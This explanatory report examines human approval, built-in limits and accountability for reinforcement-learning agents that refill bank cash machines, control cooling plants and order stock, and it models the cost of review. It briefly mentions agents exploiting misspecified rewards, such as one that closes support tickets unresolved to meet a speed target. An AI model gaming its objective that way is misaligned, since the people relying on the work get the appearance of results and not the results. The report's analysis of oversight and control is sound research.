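# Human approval and accountability for reinforcement learning agents in operational risk management

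## What approval changes for a learning agent, and who answers for its actions

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and reward which action to take in each situation. Companies have used RL agents to dispatch cars, set prices, order stock and run cooling plants, and each company has had to decide how much of the agent's conduct a person must approve. A supervised agent needs a person's approval before an action takes effect (the term is unrelated to "supervised learning", another branch of machine learning). An autonomous agent can act without approval, within limits and under some monitoring. The choice between them affects how well the operation runs, how much harm occurs and who is accountable for that harm.

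### An agent that fills cash machines

Suppose a bank runs 400 cash machines and trains an RL agent to set how much cash a van delivers to each one every night. The state is the information available when the agent decides, such as the cash left in the machine, the day of the week and whether a public holiday is coming up. The action is the amount to load. The reward is a number that the bank's software computes after each day. It might be the negative of the sum of the van's cost, the interest lost on idle banknotes and a penalty for every customer who finds the machine empty. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the state into an action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of rewards over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

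Because the sum runs over many days, a good action can look bad on the night. A small delivery on Thursday may be right because the van passes the machine cheaply on Friday, but a planner who sees one figure at a time has trouble checking that. In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, a RAND report on military command, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) expected trust problems wherever an RL system runs a process too large for people to evaluate. They thought this might confine RL to work that people already do. They had no measurements to support this judgement, but the difficulty is real for anyone who must approve or reject an agent's actions.

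The reward also covers only what the engineers wrote into it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a "specification gap" between what an organisation wants and the objective it writes. In their example, an agent told to resolve tickets quickly closes them unresolved. Similarly, if a bank forgot to include the penalty for empty cash machines, its agent would hardly ever send the van to refill them. This is a good reason to have a planner, who would notice the problem within days.

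Approval only filters the actions of an agent whose policy is frozen, but it also shapes the data that a learning agent trains on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) separates training, in which the software updates the policy, from execution, in which the policy stays frozen. The ride-hailing company DiDi learned from records of past trips and then put fixed values into its live dispatch system, whereas a hotel pricing system kept updating from its actual revenue during live operation. If planners refuse every delivery under £20,000 that a learning agent proposes, the log will contain no small deliveries, and further training on that log cannot show that they would have worked. Rawat discusses the general problem in terms of coverage, meaning whether a log contains the actions that the policy under study would take.

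### From approving every order to acting alone

There are several arrangements between requiring a person to approve every order and requiring no approval at all. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) set out a five-point scale for bank agents in *Recursive Governance*. They had agents built on large language models in mind, but the scale describes only the person's role, so it fits an RL agent equally well.

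| Level | The person's part (Narayanan and Nagaraj) | In the cash-machine example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approves every action | A planner says yes to each of 400 orders before a van leaves |
| 2 | Can intervene before a timeout | Orders go out at 8 p.m. unless a planner stops them |
| 3 | Reviews logs once a day | A planner reads last night's orders each morning |
| 4 | Sees exceptions only | A planner sees the orders that software flags as unusual |
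| 5 | Reviews no individual action | Orders go out alone, within a cap per machine and per night |

The caps in the last row are built-in limits: bounds that software enforces without anyone deciding anything. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, make them part of the definition of their highest tier of autonomy. At that tier nobody approves an action as it happens, software blocks whatever falls outside the permitted range, and the system drops into a tested safe state when it cannot continue. Their example is card-fraud screening, which has milliseconds to decline a payment. One tier down, the agent handles the whole task and asks a person for help when it is uncertain, and here Hsu and colleagues put the risk in the handoff. People who watch a competent machine grow slow and inattentive. An agent that acts alone within well-tested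 limits may therefore be safer, they argue, than one whose human fallback is unreliable. (When an agent should hand over is a modelling question of its own, which researchers have studied in simulated power grids and with coding agents.)

Requiring approval is a safeguard only if the reviewer might refuse it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough, can turn level 1 into level 5 without any change in settings. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues would classify a deployment by its logs rather than its configuration file. If the logs show reviewers approving proposals reflexively, instead of taking time over them and editing or rejecting some, the deployment counts as the more autonomous tier. They also suggest occasionally adding harmless but materially wrong proposals to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

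An organisation can set different levels of approval for different actions. Hsu and colleagues grade actions by how reversible they are, from reading a record, to opening a ticket, to releasing a wire transfer or changing access rights. On that measure alone, they rate an unsupervised agent that only reads data as lower risk than an assistant that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), which presents an RL framework for chronic disease care, sorts proposed actions similarly. Refill reminders go out automatically, routine medication increases go to a clinician for review with a default, and anything above the risk threshold or outside the agent's experience waits for a clinician's decision.

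That framework moves more decisions into the automatic group as the agent's record grows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same recommendation, because approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of them. The advice is sensible, but its weakness is that it relies on the agent's record. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, stresses that the upper bound on the error rate stays above zero even when no errors have been observed. After 1,000 independent orders without a mistake, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a bank that places 146,000 orders a year could still have more than 400 bad ones.

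### Operational risk, accountability and liability

Banks class this kind of problem as operational risk. The Basel Committee's *OPE10 Definitions and application*, part of the international capital standards for banks, defines the term as covering losses from outside events and from failures or inadequacies in a bank's processes, people and systems, such as compensation the bank pays over an empty machine. It includes legal risk, such as fines and settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk, such as customers coming to think less of the bank. Guidelines from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) treat sound management of operational risk as a reflection of how effective the board and senior managers are, so on that view an agent's mistake is already a management problem.

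Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

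An RL agent can supply information, in the form of a log, but little else. Nobody can fine or dismiss it. Darapaneni and colleagues make a related point: an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so incentive pay, the usual remedy when managers stray from what owners want, has no effect on it. The remaining options are to monitor the agent and limit what it can do, and the people who do this are the ones a forum can call to account.

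Causal responsibility is a separate question of which conduct or component brought about the harm. English courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. The law firm Freshfields notes in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) that this is hard to prove when nobody can see why a system did what it did. Harm also often has several causes. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that misreads a vendor's web page and places forty orders before anyone looks. The page, the software that fetched it, the model, the authority to order and the slow review cycle all contributed. They conclude that no liability rule can work without a record of each step.

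Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on AI harms under English private law. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that AI can neither owe duties nor incur liability, and that an employer may have to pay for harm that employees cause while using it. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel thought it highly likely that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen acts of that kind. Much would depend on the supervision that someone exercised "or should have" exercised. A bank that removes the planner could therefore still be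 liable, and the lack of a planner may form part of the claim against it.

Different parties may cause a failure, have to explain it and pay for it. For example, a supplier's calendar feed might put a public holiday on the wrong date. The agent then orders too little cash for all 400 machines, a planner approves the whole list in forty seconds, and the machines are empty by Saturday noon. The feed error, the agent's policy and the planner's approval all contributed to the shortage. The head of cash operations has to explain it to the bank's risk committee. Who pays depends on the bank's terms with its customers and its contract with the supplier, and the planner most likely pays nothing.

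### The net cost of approval

The net cost of approval is the labour of review, the delay, and the value lost when reviewers refuse good actions, minus the harm that approval prevents. Lonkar, writing about software that reads financial documents, recommends that firms record four results of a review: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, needlessly changes a correct output, or escalates an unclear case. Only the correction clearly justifies the reviewer's time, so the number of completed reviews shows very little about what review achieves.

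Darapaneni and colleagues offer a small model of the trade-off. Let a be the share of the agent's actions that take effect without review, c the cost of one review, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action considered by itself, and β the degree to which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

The first term is review labour and the second is harm. The factor (1 + βa) increases the harm from each unreviewed action as more of the other actions also go unreviewed. The model includes β because an agent that misreads a page gets every order the page influences wrong until someone corrects the page or stops the agent, whereas a clerk who misreads it makes one bad order.

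To find the cheapest share, differentiate: T′(a) = −c + h + 2βha. Letting slightly more go unreviewed saves c and adds h(1 + 2βa) in harm, and the two balance at

a* = (c − h) / (2βh).

The second derivative, 2βh, is positive, so this is a minimum. It lies strictly between 0 and 1 only when c/(1 + 2β) < h < c. Reviewing everything costs least when h, the harm from a single action, exceeds c, the cost of a review, and reviewing nothing costs least when h is c/(1 + 2β) or lower.

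Take c = 1, h = 0.3 and β = 1.5. Reviewing everything costs 1.00 per action and full autonomy costs 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. The optimum is a* = 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, where the cost is 0.73. In the cash-machine example, suppose a review takes three minutes and £2 of a planner's paid time, and an unreviewed order does 60 pence of expected harm. A night of 400 orders then costs £800 with full review, £600 with none, and about £582 if planners check 89 of them. (Darapaneni and colleagues describe h as "a third" of review cost when they report 0.78. Exactly one third gives 0.67; the published figure fits 0.3.)

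| Case (c = 1, β = 1.5) | Review everything | Full autonomy | Optimum a* | Cost at optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| h = 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| h = 0.8 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| h = 0.3, reviewers miss half the harm | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

With h = 0.3, approving everything rather than nothing has a net cost of 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25 per action. Approving the right fifth or so has a net cost of about −0.02, a small saving. Approving everything and approving nothing tie at h = c/(1 + β), which is 0.4 here, so a bank that underestimates harm by a quarter can pick the wrong one. Darapaneni and colleagues state that no one has estimated h or the other parameters anywhere, and they present the curves as illustrations of shape.

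The last row of the table is not theirs. In their formula a reviewed action costs c and nothing else, which amounts to assuming that reviewers catch every error. Suppose instead that reviewers miss a share m of the harm. Each reviewed action then costs c + mh, and the optimum becomes

a* = (c − (1 − m)h) / (2βh).

With m = 0.5, the optimum moves to 0.85/0.9 = 0.94, where the cost is 0.749. Reviewing everything costs 1.15 and reviewing nothing costs 0.750, so the optimum would save the bank only about a pound a night compared with no review. Even this estimate favours review, because it assumes that the errors reviewers miss do not spread. If they spread as unreviewed errors do, full autonomy is the cheapest arrangement for these numbers.

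These findings show that the value of approval depends heavily on how good the reviewers are, not that approval should be dropped in general. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reaches the same result by a different method. It simulates an environmental AI system that passes its doubtful cases to a reviewer. When a missed case cost 5 units, the system cost slightly more with review than without it (0.275 against 0.268). When a miss cost 100 units, review cut the cost by 78 per cent. But for review to help, the reviewer had to be right on about 93 per cent of the cases it received, which was the model's own accuracy on them. With a reviewer who was right 70 per cent of the time, overall accuracy was 84 per cent, compared with 93 per cent without review.

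Lonkar gives a rule for deciding whether to review a single output. Let q be the probability that the machine's output is right, r the error rate after review, c the cost of review, and L the loss from an error. Acting without review has an expected cost of (1 − q)L, and review has an expected cost of c + rL, so review is cheaper only if q < 1 − r − c/L. If review costs £2, an error loses £200 and the error rate after review is 2 per cent, a bank should review any output for which the machine's confidence is below 97 per cent, provided that its stated confidence is accurate. If the loss is £20, the threshold drops to 88 per cent.

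### Delay, refusals, large losses and other people's money

Review adds waiting time as well as labour, but T(a) has no term for waiting. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models human checking of AI output as a queue. The average wait grows with ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of reviewers' capacity in use. This factor is 4 at 80 per cent and 19 at 95 per cent, so waits can become very long while a team still looks merely busy. The paper also derives that reviewers under pressure will rationally check less, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. If that is right, c and m are not constants, since both get worse on the nights when the agent proposes the most. In any case, approving all 400 cash orders would take twenty hours of planners' time before the vans leave.

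The estimate also omits the cost of wrong refusals. If planners needlessly change one order in twenty, at £4 each time, the average cost of a review rises to £2.20. How often reviewers wrongly refuse will depend on what the bank punishes, since a reviewer who is blamed for losses but never for caution has a strong incentive to refuse.

The model's most important gap for operational risk is that h is an average. Sixty pence of expected harm per order could mean small, steady waste. It could also mean that one order in a million costs £600,000, which at 400 orders a night the bank would wait nearly seven years, on average, to see. T(a) is the same in both cases, even though the bank can absorb the waste and might not absorb the large loss. A cap on each night's total would prevent most of the large loss with almost no extra labour, but the model cannot represent a cap because it offers only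 review or no review. It also treats all actions as alike. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge this limitation when they recommend a schedule that sets autonomy by class of action. Some classes, such as decisions that have legal effects on a person under European data protection law, would stay at full review whatever the cost.

An organisation that minimises its own costs will count only the harm it expects to bear. When h = 0.8, the cheapest arrangement overall reviews 92 per cent of actions and costs 0.99 per action. If the bank bears a quarter of the harm and its customers bear the rest, h is only 0.2 for the bank, and full autonomy becomes its cheapest choice. Full autonomy costs the bank 0.50 per action and its customers 1.50, which together are about double the lowest total cost. Liability rules can make the bank bear the harm it would otherwise ignore, so who pays afterwards directly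 affects how much approval an organisation chooses beforehand.

### Evidence from outside the bank

A trial could supply these numbers by running one RL agent on two matched sets of machines, requiring human approval on only one, and recording labour, delay, refusals and losses for long enough to capture rare events. No trial published up to December 2026 appears to have done this in a bank's operational risk function. Neighbouring fields have little more evidence. A review of AI agents in network operations, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), found no study focused mainly on people's long-term performance alongside a working language-model agent.

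The existing evidence is fragmented. Learning agents have been used in live cooling plants and stock ordering, with measured results, though these seldom compare approval with no approval. Retailers have measured what happens when staff override an ordinary ordering system, which isolates human discretion but involves no RL agent. Simulations can vary the rule for handing over control while holding everything else constant, but their environments are artificial. Trading losses, software failures and vehicle accidents have no control group, so they cannot provide a value for h or β. The investigations, settlements and judgments that follow them can show who paid.

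## Cooling control at Google and in two commercial buildings

Google first had people vet each change that its cooling software proposed, and later let the software make the changes itself. Its data centres are therefore an obvious place to look for what is lost by requiring approval, but this cannot be worked out from the published figures. A cooling plant uses chillers, pumps and cooling towers to move heat from the servers to the outside air, and its settings affect one another. For example, producing colder water in the towers takes more power but reduces the load on the chillers.

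### From recommendations to direct control

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had a system that only gave advice. Evans and Gao (2016) explain in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that the team trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommendations would stay within operating limits. In a test at one live data centre, the team switched the recommendations on and off, and cooling took 40 per cent less energy with them on. The site's total overhead, which also includes electrical losses, fell by 15 per cent.

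Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out themselves. They learned from them, for instance, that spreading the cooling load over more machines helps. But according to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the operators also said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. The push to drop approval therefore came from the people who gave it. Gamble and Gao do not say how many recommendations the operators refused, so it is unclear whether the vetting prevented any harm.

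By August 2018 the software controlled cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it takes a snapshot of the sensor readings, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The software picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that also satisfies the safety limits, and sends it to the data centre. The local control system checks the actions again before carrying them out. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for this process.

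| Safeguard | What it does | Who acts while the plant runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Drops actions in which the agent has low confidence | Software |
| Two-layer verification | Checks actions against the operators' list of limits, then against the local system's own limits | Software, using limits set in advance |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact | Software |
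| Continuous monitoring | Watches for broken limits | Software |
| Automatic failover | Puts the system in a neutral state if the agent breaks a limit | Software |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover | Software |
| Backup rules | Run the plant after it leaves AI control | Software |
| Human override | Replaces any action of the agent | Operator |

Seven of the eight safeguards need no decision from anyone on shift. Instead of approving each action, operators now approved in advance the range within which the agent could act. The backup rules matter as much as the override, because when an operator leaves AI control, conventional automation takes over and the operator does not have to run the plant manually. Gamble and Gao describe the system as safe and dependable, but they do not report how often it failed over or how often operators took control.

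### Why the two savings figures do not put a price on approval

When direct control began, the cooling systems were 12 per cent more efficient than in the period before it. Nine months later the improvement was about 30 per cent. The gap of about ten percentage points between this and the 40 per cent of 2016 should not be attributed to removing people, for several reasons.

The 2016 figure is the fall in energy used for cooling at one site, measured by switching the recommendations on and off. The 2018 figure covers more than one site and is the fall in energy used per ton of cooling, where a ton is a rate of heat removal of about 3.5 kilowatts. Both figures could describe the same plant, because a plant that needs 30 per cent less energy per ton and has 14 per cent less heat to remove uses about 40 per cent less energy in total (0.70 × 0.86 ≈ 0.60).

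The baselines differ too. Gamble and Gao compare direct control with the plants' history before AI control, but do not say whether operators were already following recommendations for part of that time. If they were, the 30 per cent saving is in addition to some of the earlier savings. Their graph shows a trailing twelve-month figure, which smooths out the effects of weather but mixes early results with later ones.

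Google also confined the 2018 system to a narrower operating range than it might have allowed, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Any shortfall in savings compared with 2016 could come from those tighter limits. Dropping approval may well have reduced savings mainly through these limits, but nobody has published the size of that reduction. Measuring it would require running one plant within one range of permitted settings, with operators approving the actions on some days and not on others.

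*AI cooling optimization* (2026), from Uptime Institute, a research body for data-centre operators, still calls the 40 per cent figure the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what operators can save at their own sites.

### Whether Google's system is reinforcement learning

Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning". Rawat will not count the system as a confirmed case unless a public primary source shows that the controller used RL rather than predictive control, in which software forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) come closest to providing such a source in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, where they call their own core RL algorithm "similar" to Google's. Most of them worked at DeepMind or Google, so they were in a position to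 know.

The two categories differ little here, because the agent that Luo and colleagues built also forecasts the results of possible actions and picks among them. It counts as RL because it learns the value of actions from experience, deliberately tries uncertain ones and retrains on the results. Google's system is probably RL in the same sense. The label matters little for approval, since operators faced the same stream of machine-made decisions either way.

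### The BCOOLER agent

Luo and colleagues tested their agent, BCOOLER, with Trane, a company that provides building management systems. One site was a chiller plant on a university campus, and the other was a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Demand for cooling changes more in such places than in a data centre because people come and go.

Every five minutes the agent read 50 sensor values and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run. The reward rₜ was the negative of the energy that the plant used in that step. The task was to find the policy π that would

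maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ]

subject to x ≤ aₜ ≤ y at every step, and c(future sensor readings) ≤ u.

Here aₜ is the set of chosen settings, and x and y are the lowest and highest values allowed. The function c summarises a series of future readings, for instance by taking the highest water temperature, and u is the limit on that summary. The agent had 59 limits on its settings and 24 on sensor readings. Software can guarantee that the settings stay within their limits, because it can check each one before sending it. It can only predict whether the sensor readings will, since the weather and the occupants also affect them.

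In practice the team dropped the discount factor γ and had the agent look 15 minutes ahead. One reason was that facility managers find a fixed horizon easier to understand. (Alibaba's structured ordering policy for stock is also easier for staff to interpret, as Rawat notes.)

The predictions came from an ensemble of ten neural networks with the same design. Each started from different random weights and received the data in a different order. Their predictions tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations, so the spread indicates how uncertain the agent is. Each network predicted energy use and the 24 sensor readings that were subject to limits, and the team retrained the networks every day.

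Even a coarse grid contains about ten million combinations of settings. The software applied the limits on settings first, which left about 100,000 candidates, and then removed every candidate for which

μ + σ > u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions for a sensor reading and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the average prediction is 44.2°F. A candidate with a standard deviation of 0.5 stays in, at 44.7, whereas one with a standard deviation of 1.0 drops out, at 45.2. The agent therefore keeps further from a limit when it is less sure.

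The agent treated energy in the same cautious way, usually choosing the action with the lowest total of predicted use plus one standard deviation. In 5 per cent of steps it explored instead, and subtracted the standard deviation. If one action has a predicted use of 300 kilowatts with a standard deviation of 5, and another 295 with a standard deviation of 15, the agent normally chooses the first (305 against 310). When exploring, it favours the second (280 against 295), because it would learn more from that action.

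Hand-written rules, not the agent, determined how many chillers ran, because chillers could switch on or off at most once every two hours and the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead. The building management system also ran its own safety checks and could change a setting before passing it to the equipment.

### What the trials measured

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's existing controller, a set of rules called the Sequence of Operations, ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects would not affect the other's results. They compared the controllers using hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

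BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy than the old rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and it kept sensor readings within their limits about as often. The team had tuned the old rules before the trial, so savings compared with an ordinary plant would probably be larger. The agent did best in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment had spare capacity and the agent had more options to choose from.

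Savings also grew during the trial, as they had at Google. Luo and colleagues suggest that more training data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement may have contributed. Gamble and Gao attribute Google's rise from 12 to 30 per cent to more data, but they did not run another controller on alternate days for comparison, so fixes and other changes at the plants could explain part of the rise.

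The results from the two commercial buildings are much better evidence than Google's that a learning agent can beat a good set of rules. But they don't measure human approval, because nobody approved individual settings under either controller.

### What approving every action would have taken

A five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day. If a person spent two minutes on each, reviewing a day's decisions would take 9.6 hours. Over three months, with the agent in charge every other day, reviewers at one site would have faced about 13,000 decisions. Someone would also have to be present for all 24 hours, because a new decision would arrive every five minutes.

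At an assumed wage of £30 an hour, 9.6 hours of review costs £288 a day, or £1 per decision. For the savings to cover this, the plant would have to spend £3,200 a day on electricity if the agent saved 9 per cent, or about £2,200 if it saved 13 per cent. Smaller plants would lose money by using the agent under these terms, even if reviewers never refused a good action.

Human review would also have to be fast, because Luo and colleagues needed each decision within one minute of fresh sensor readings. A reviewer could instead approve an hour's settings at once, but the agent would then lose much of its ability to react to the weather and the building's occupants.

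Reviewers would probably also refuse some good actions. At one point the chilled water had a limit of 45°F, and BCOOLER set a chiller to 47°F. This looks like an error. However, the chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than the main sensor to which the limit applied, so a setting of 47 produced water that the main sensor measured at 45. The agent had learned to correct for the mismatch. A careful reviewer with a list of limits might well have refused the setting and wasted energy. (The reviewer would have had a point if the main sensor was the faulty one.)

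Reviewing exploratory decisions would raise similar problems. The agent makes about 14 of these a day (5 per cent of 288), partly because their outcomes are uncertain, and a reviewer is likely to find them the hardest to accept. They were necessary because the old rules had repeated the same settings so often that networks trained on their records made predictions that took no account of the settings. The team trained only on data from BCOOLER's own control, although it had about ten times as much data from the old rules. If reviewers had rejected unfamiliar settings, the new data would have been more repetitive, like the data from the old rules.

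### The difficulty of writing limits down

Built-in limits avoid this work, but people have to write them. The facility managers found it easy to judge whether a situation was acceptable, but much harder to list every unacceptable situation in advance in a form that software could use, because they had never needed to. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some of which managers could change over time. Luo and colleagues also tried to find out how heavily to penalise small violations, but could not get usable figures.

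The limits sometimes contradicted each other, and in some cycles no candidates passed the software's filter. The team then worked with Trane to find the conflict and decide which limits the plant really needed. They also compared BCOOLER's choices with those of the old rules. Several times, the old rules had taken an action that the new limits prohibited, so the team relaxed those limits.

The limits in all of these examples were too tight, perhaps because that kind of mistake is easier to notice. An overly tight limit soon leaves the agent with no options, or with worse ones than the old controller had, while a missing limit can stay hidden until the agent does something nobody wanted. The risk of missing limits is the best argument for keeping some human review during an agent's first weeks, since the managers were already good at judging particular cases. Those reviews could happen after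 the fact, as the comparisons with the old rules did, and each objection could become a new limit.

Writing the limits still takes much less work than approving every action. Even if each of the 83 limits took an hour to write, the total would be less than the time needed to review nine days of actions at two minutes each.

People also controlled whether the agent ran. The old rules controlled the plant by default, and BCOOLER's settings took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. The plant automatically returned to the old rules if the agent broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted action. The research team and Trane could each turn the agent off if its choices made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to flip the switch before it could resume.

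### Deployments and surveys since then

Other companies have also used learning agents to control cooling. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that an approach in use since 2021 cut supply fan energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent in one pilot region. The agent learned in a simulator, so its early mistakes did not affect the real plant.

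The most detailed account of a recent deployment comes from China. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on past records and ran it in two rooms of a commercial data centre for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. The agent controlled the fans and water valves of the rooms' air-cooling units. It broke no safety limits, and the units used 14 to 21 per cent less energy, relative to the servers' energy use, than they did under the conventional controllers.

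The data centre's operator widened the agent's authority in stages, from 4 of the 11 units in a room to 6 and then to all of them. The ratio fell by 14 to 18 per cent in the May tests, when the agent controlled only some units, and by 20 and 21 per cent in the last autumn tests, when it controlled every unit. Season and server load had changed in between, but separate tests with different numbers of units showed the same pattern. The operator's caution therefore reduced savings by perhaps a few percentage points while it lasted, but it also meant that a bad policy could have affected only part of the room.

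The savings may be slightly overstated. The agent tended to slow the fans and open the water valves a little more, and the ratio leaves out the energy needed to chill the extra water. Zhan and colleagues expect that effect to be marginal. On their small test system with 22 servers, two rival learning methods let the air supplied to the servers exceed its temperature limit, which would be unacceptable in a working data centre.

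Deployments like this remain rare in the research literature. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) examined 28 studies of control methods. Eighteen tested their methods only in simulation, and five tested them on physical hardware or in a working facility. These counts are rough because they are based on abstracts.

Some of the simulation work could make human review quicker. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) simulates the liquid cooling at Frontier, a supercomputer in the United States. It converts trained RL policies into decision trees, which people can read, and into language models that explain each action in words. If explanations cut a review from two minutes to thirty seconds, reviewing a day's decisions would take 2.4 hours instead of 9.6, though the reviewer would still have to be available every five minutes.

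Most data centre operators are not ready for the arrangement Google adopted in 2018. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked operators what they would let a properly trained AI system do. Only 31 per cent would let it adjust equipment settings, such as cooling temperatures, within pre-defined ranges, down from 35 per cent in 2025. While 71 per cent would trust it to analyse sensor data and prioritise alarms, only 16 per cent would let it change equipment configurations. The question did not specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that many answers reflect what operators have read about consumer chatbots.

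### Who answers for the plant

Gamble and Gao write that operators are "always in control" because they can leave AI control at any time. This is true of the plant as a whole, but no operator chooses the individual settings. If the agent overheats a server room while staying within its limits, the people to question are those at the organisation running the plant who approved the limits, switched the agent on, or perhaps should have switched it off. Google also built the agent it uses, so it cannot blame another company.

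Responsibility was more divided in the two commercial buildings. DeepMind and Google built the agent, Trane controlled the switch, and the facility managers helped write the limits. If the clinic had become too warm, the cause might have been a bad prediction, a missing limit or a faulty sensor, each the responsibility of a different party. Luo and colleagues report no such incident and do not say who would have paid for one.

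The right to switch the agent off can also make operators look more responsible than they are. An operator can fairly answer for ignoring an alarm, but not for missing one odd setting among 288. Operators also need to know the plant well enough to recognise trouble, and they may get less practice once software runs it. In *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026), Uptime Institute says worries about the effect of AI tools on staff performance are valid, especially as newer models make more of the operational decisions. Managers decide how many plants each operator watches and how often operators practise running them without the agent, so managers should answer for whether the override works.

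## Stock ordering at Alibaba and the cost of overrides in retail

Retailers have better evidence than cooling engineers about what happens when people override a machine's decisions. Many retailers let staff change the orders or prices that software proposes, and a few have measured the effect on profit. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, instead let an RL agent make the final ordering decisions. Its results show how well such an agent can perform, but the best measurements of overrides come from companies whose tools do not use RL.

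### From advice to final orders

Alibaba's earlier software recommended orders that human buyers could override. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin et al., 2023) describes a newer RL system whose orders were final.

Ordering is difficult partly because suppliers react to the size of an order. A large order can take longer to arrive (a longer lead time), and the supplier may deliver only part of it (a lower fill rate). Earlier research on stock control had ignored these effects. Alibaba started with a single agent that learned from data such as page views and social media trends, then moved to a multi-agent version that also learned how suppliers respond. This version used fictitious play, a procedure from game theory in which each player repeatedly picks the best reply to the other's past behaviour.

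*When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers, gives an example of what the model might estimate. Doubling an order could lengthen the lead time by 30 per cent and cut the fill rate by 20 per cent. Suppose a warehouse sells 100 units a day, holds ten days' stock and normally receives a full order of 1,000 units after ten days. If a nervous buyer orders 2,000 units, only 1,600 arrive, and they take 13 days. The warehouse has nothing to sell for three days, so the larger order causes the shortage the buyer wanted to prevent.

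From August 2020 to November 2021, the researchers compared human buyers with the algorithms at Tmall Mart, Alibaba's online supermarket. Under the algorithms, products ran out less often even though the supermarket held less stock. Retailers usually face a trade-off between the two, since the simplest way to avoid empty shelves is to hold more stock.

The difference was most striking during China's COVID-19 lockdowns. Human buyers placed larger orders, yet their products sold out more often, because suppliers took longer to deliver when every retailer wanted more. Such panic buying feeds the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass up the supply chain. The algorithms had learned that suppliers were behaving differently and avoided much of this. The result is a useful warning for the many managers who would want people back in charge during a crisis. But the researchers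 had designed the agent to learn the main mechanism of this crisis, which was slower and smaller deliveries.

For goods with sales of $10 million a day, the researchers estimated that the single-agent version could add $19 million a year to profit, or about 0.5 per cent of annual sales, and the multi-agent version $31 million, or about 0.8 per cent. The $12 million difference is an estimate of the annual value of modelling the supplier.

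Alibaba's algorithms ordered slow-moving products, such as toilet brushes, while buyers concentrated on fast-moving ones, such as toilet paper. The number of products each buyer managed, previously up to thousands, fell by 70 per cent. Products with frequent promotions and price changes still needed people to coordinate orders with marketing. Suppliers also sometimes share inside information with a buyer, and they may find it odd to have no person to deal with. By November 2021 the algorithms were replenishing more than half of Tmall's products. According to a profile of one of the researchers, Chicago Booth's Linwei Xin, adoption at Tmall Mart was over 65 per cent.

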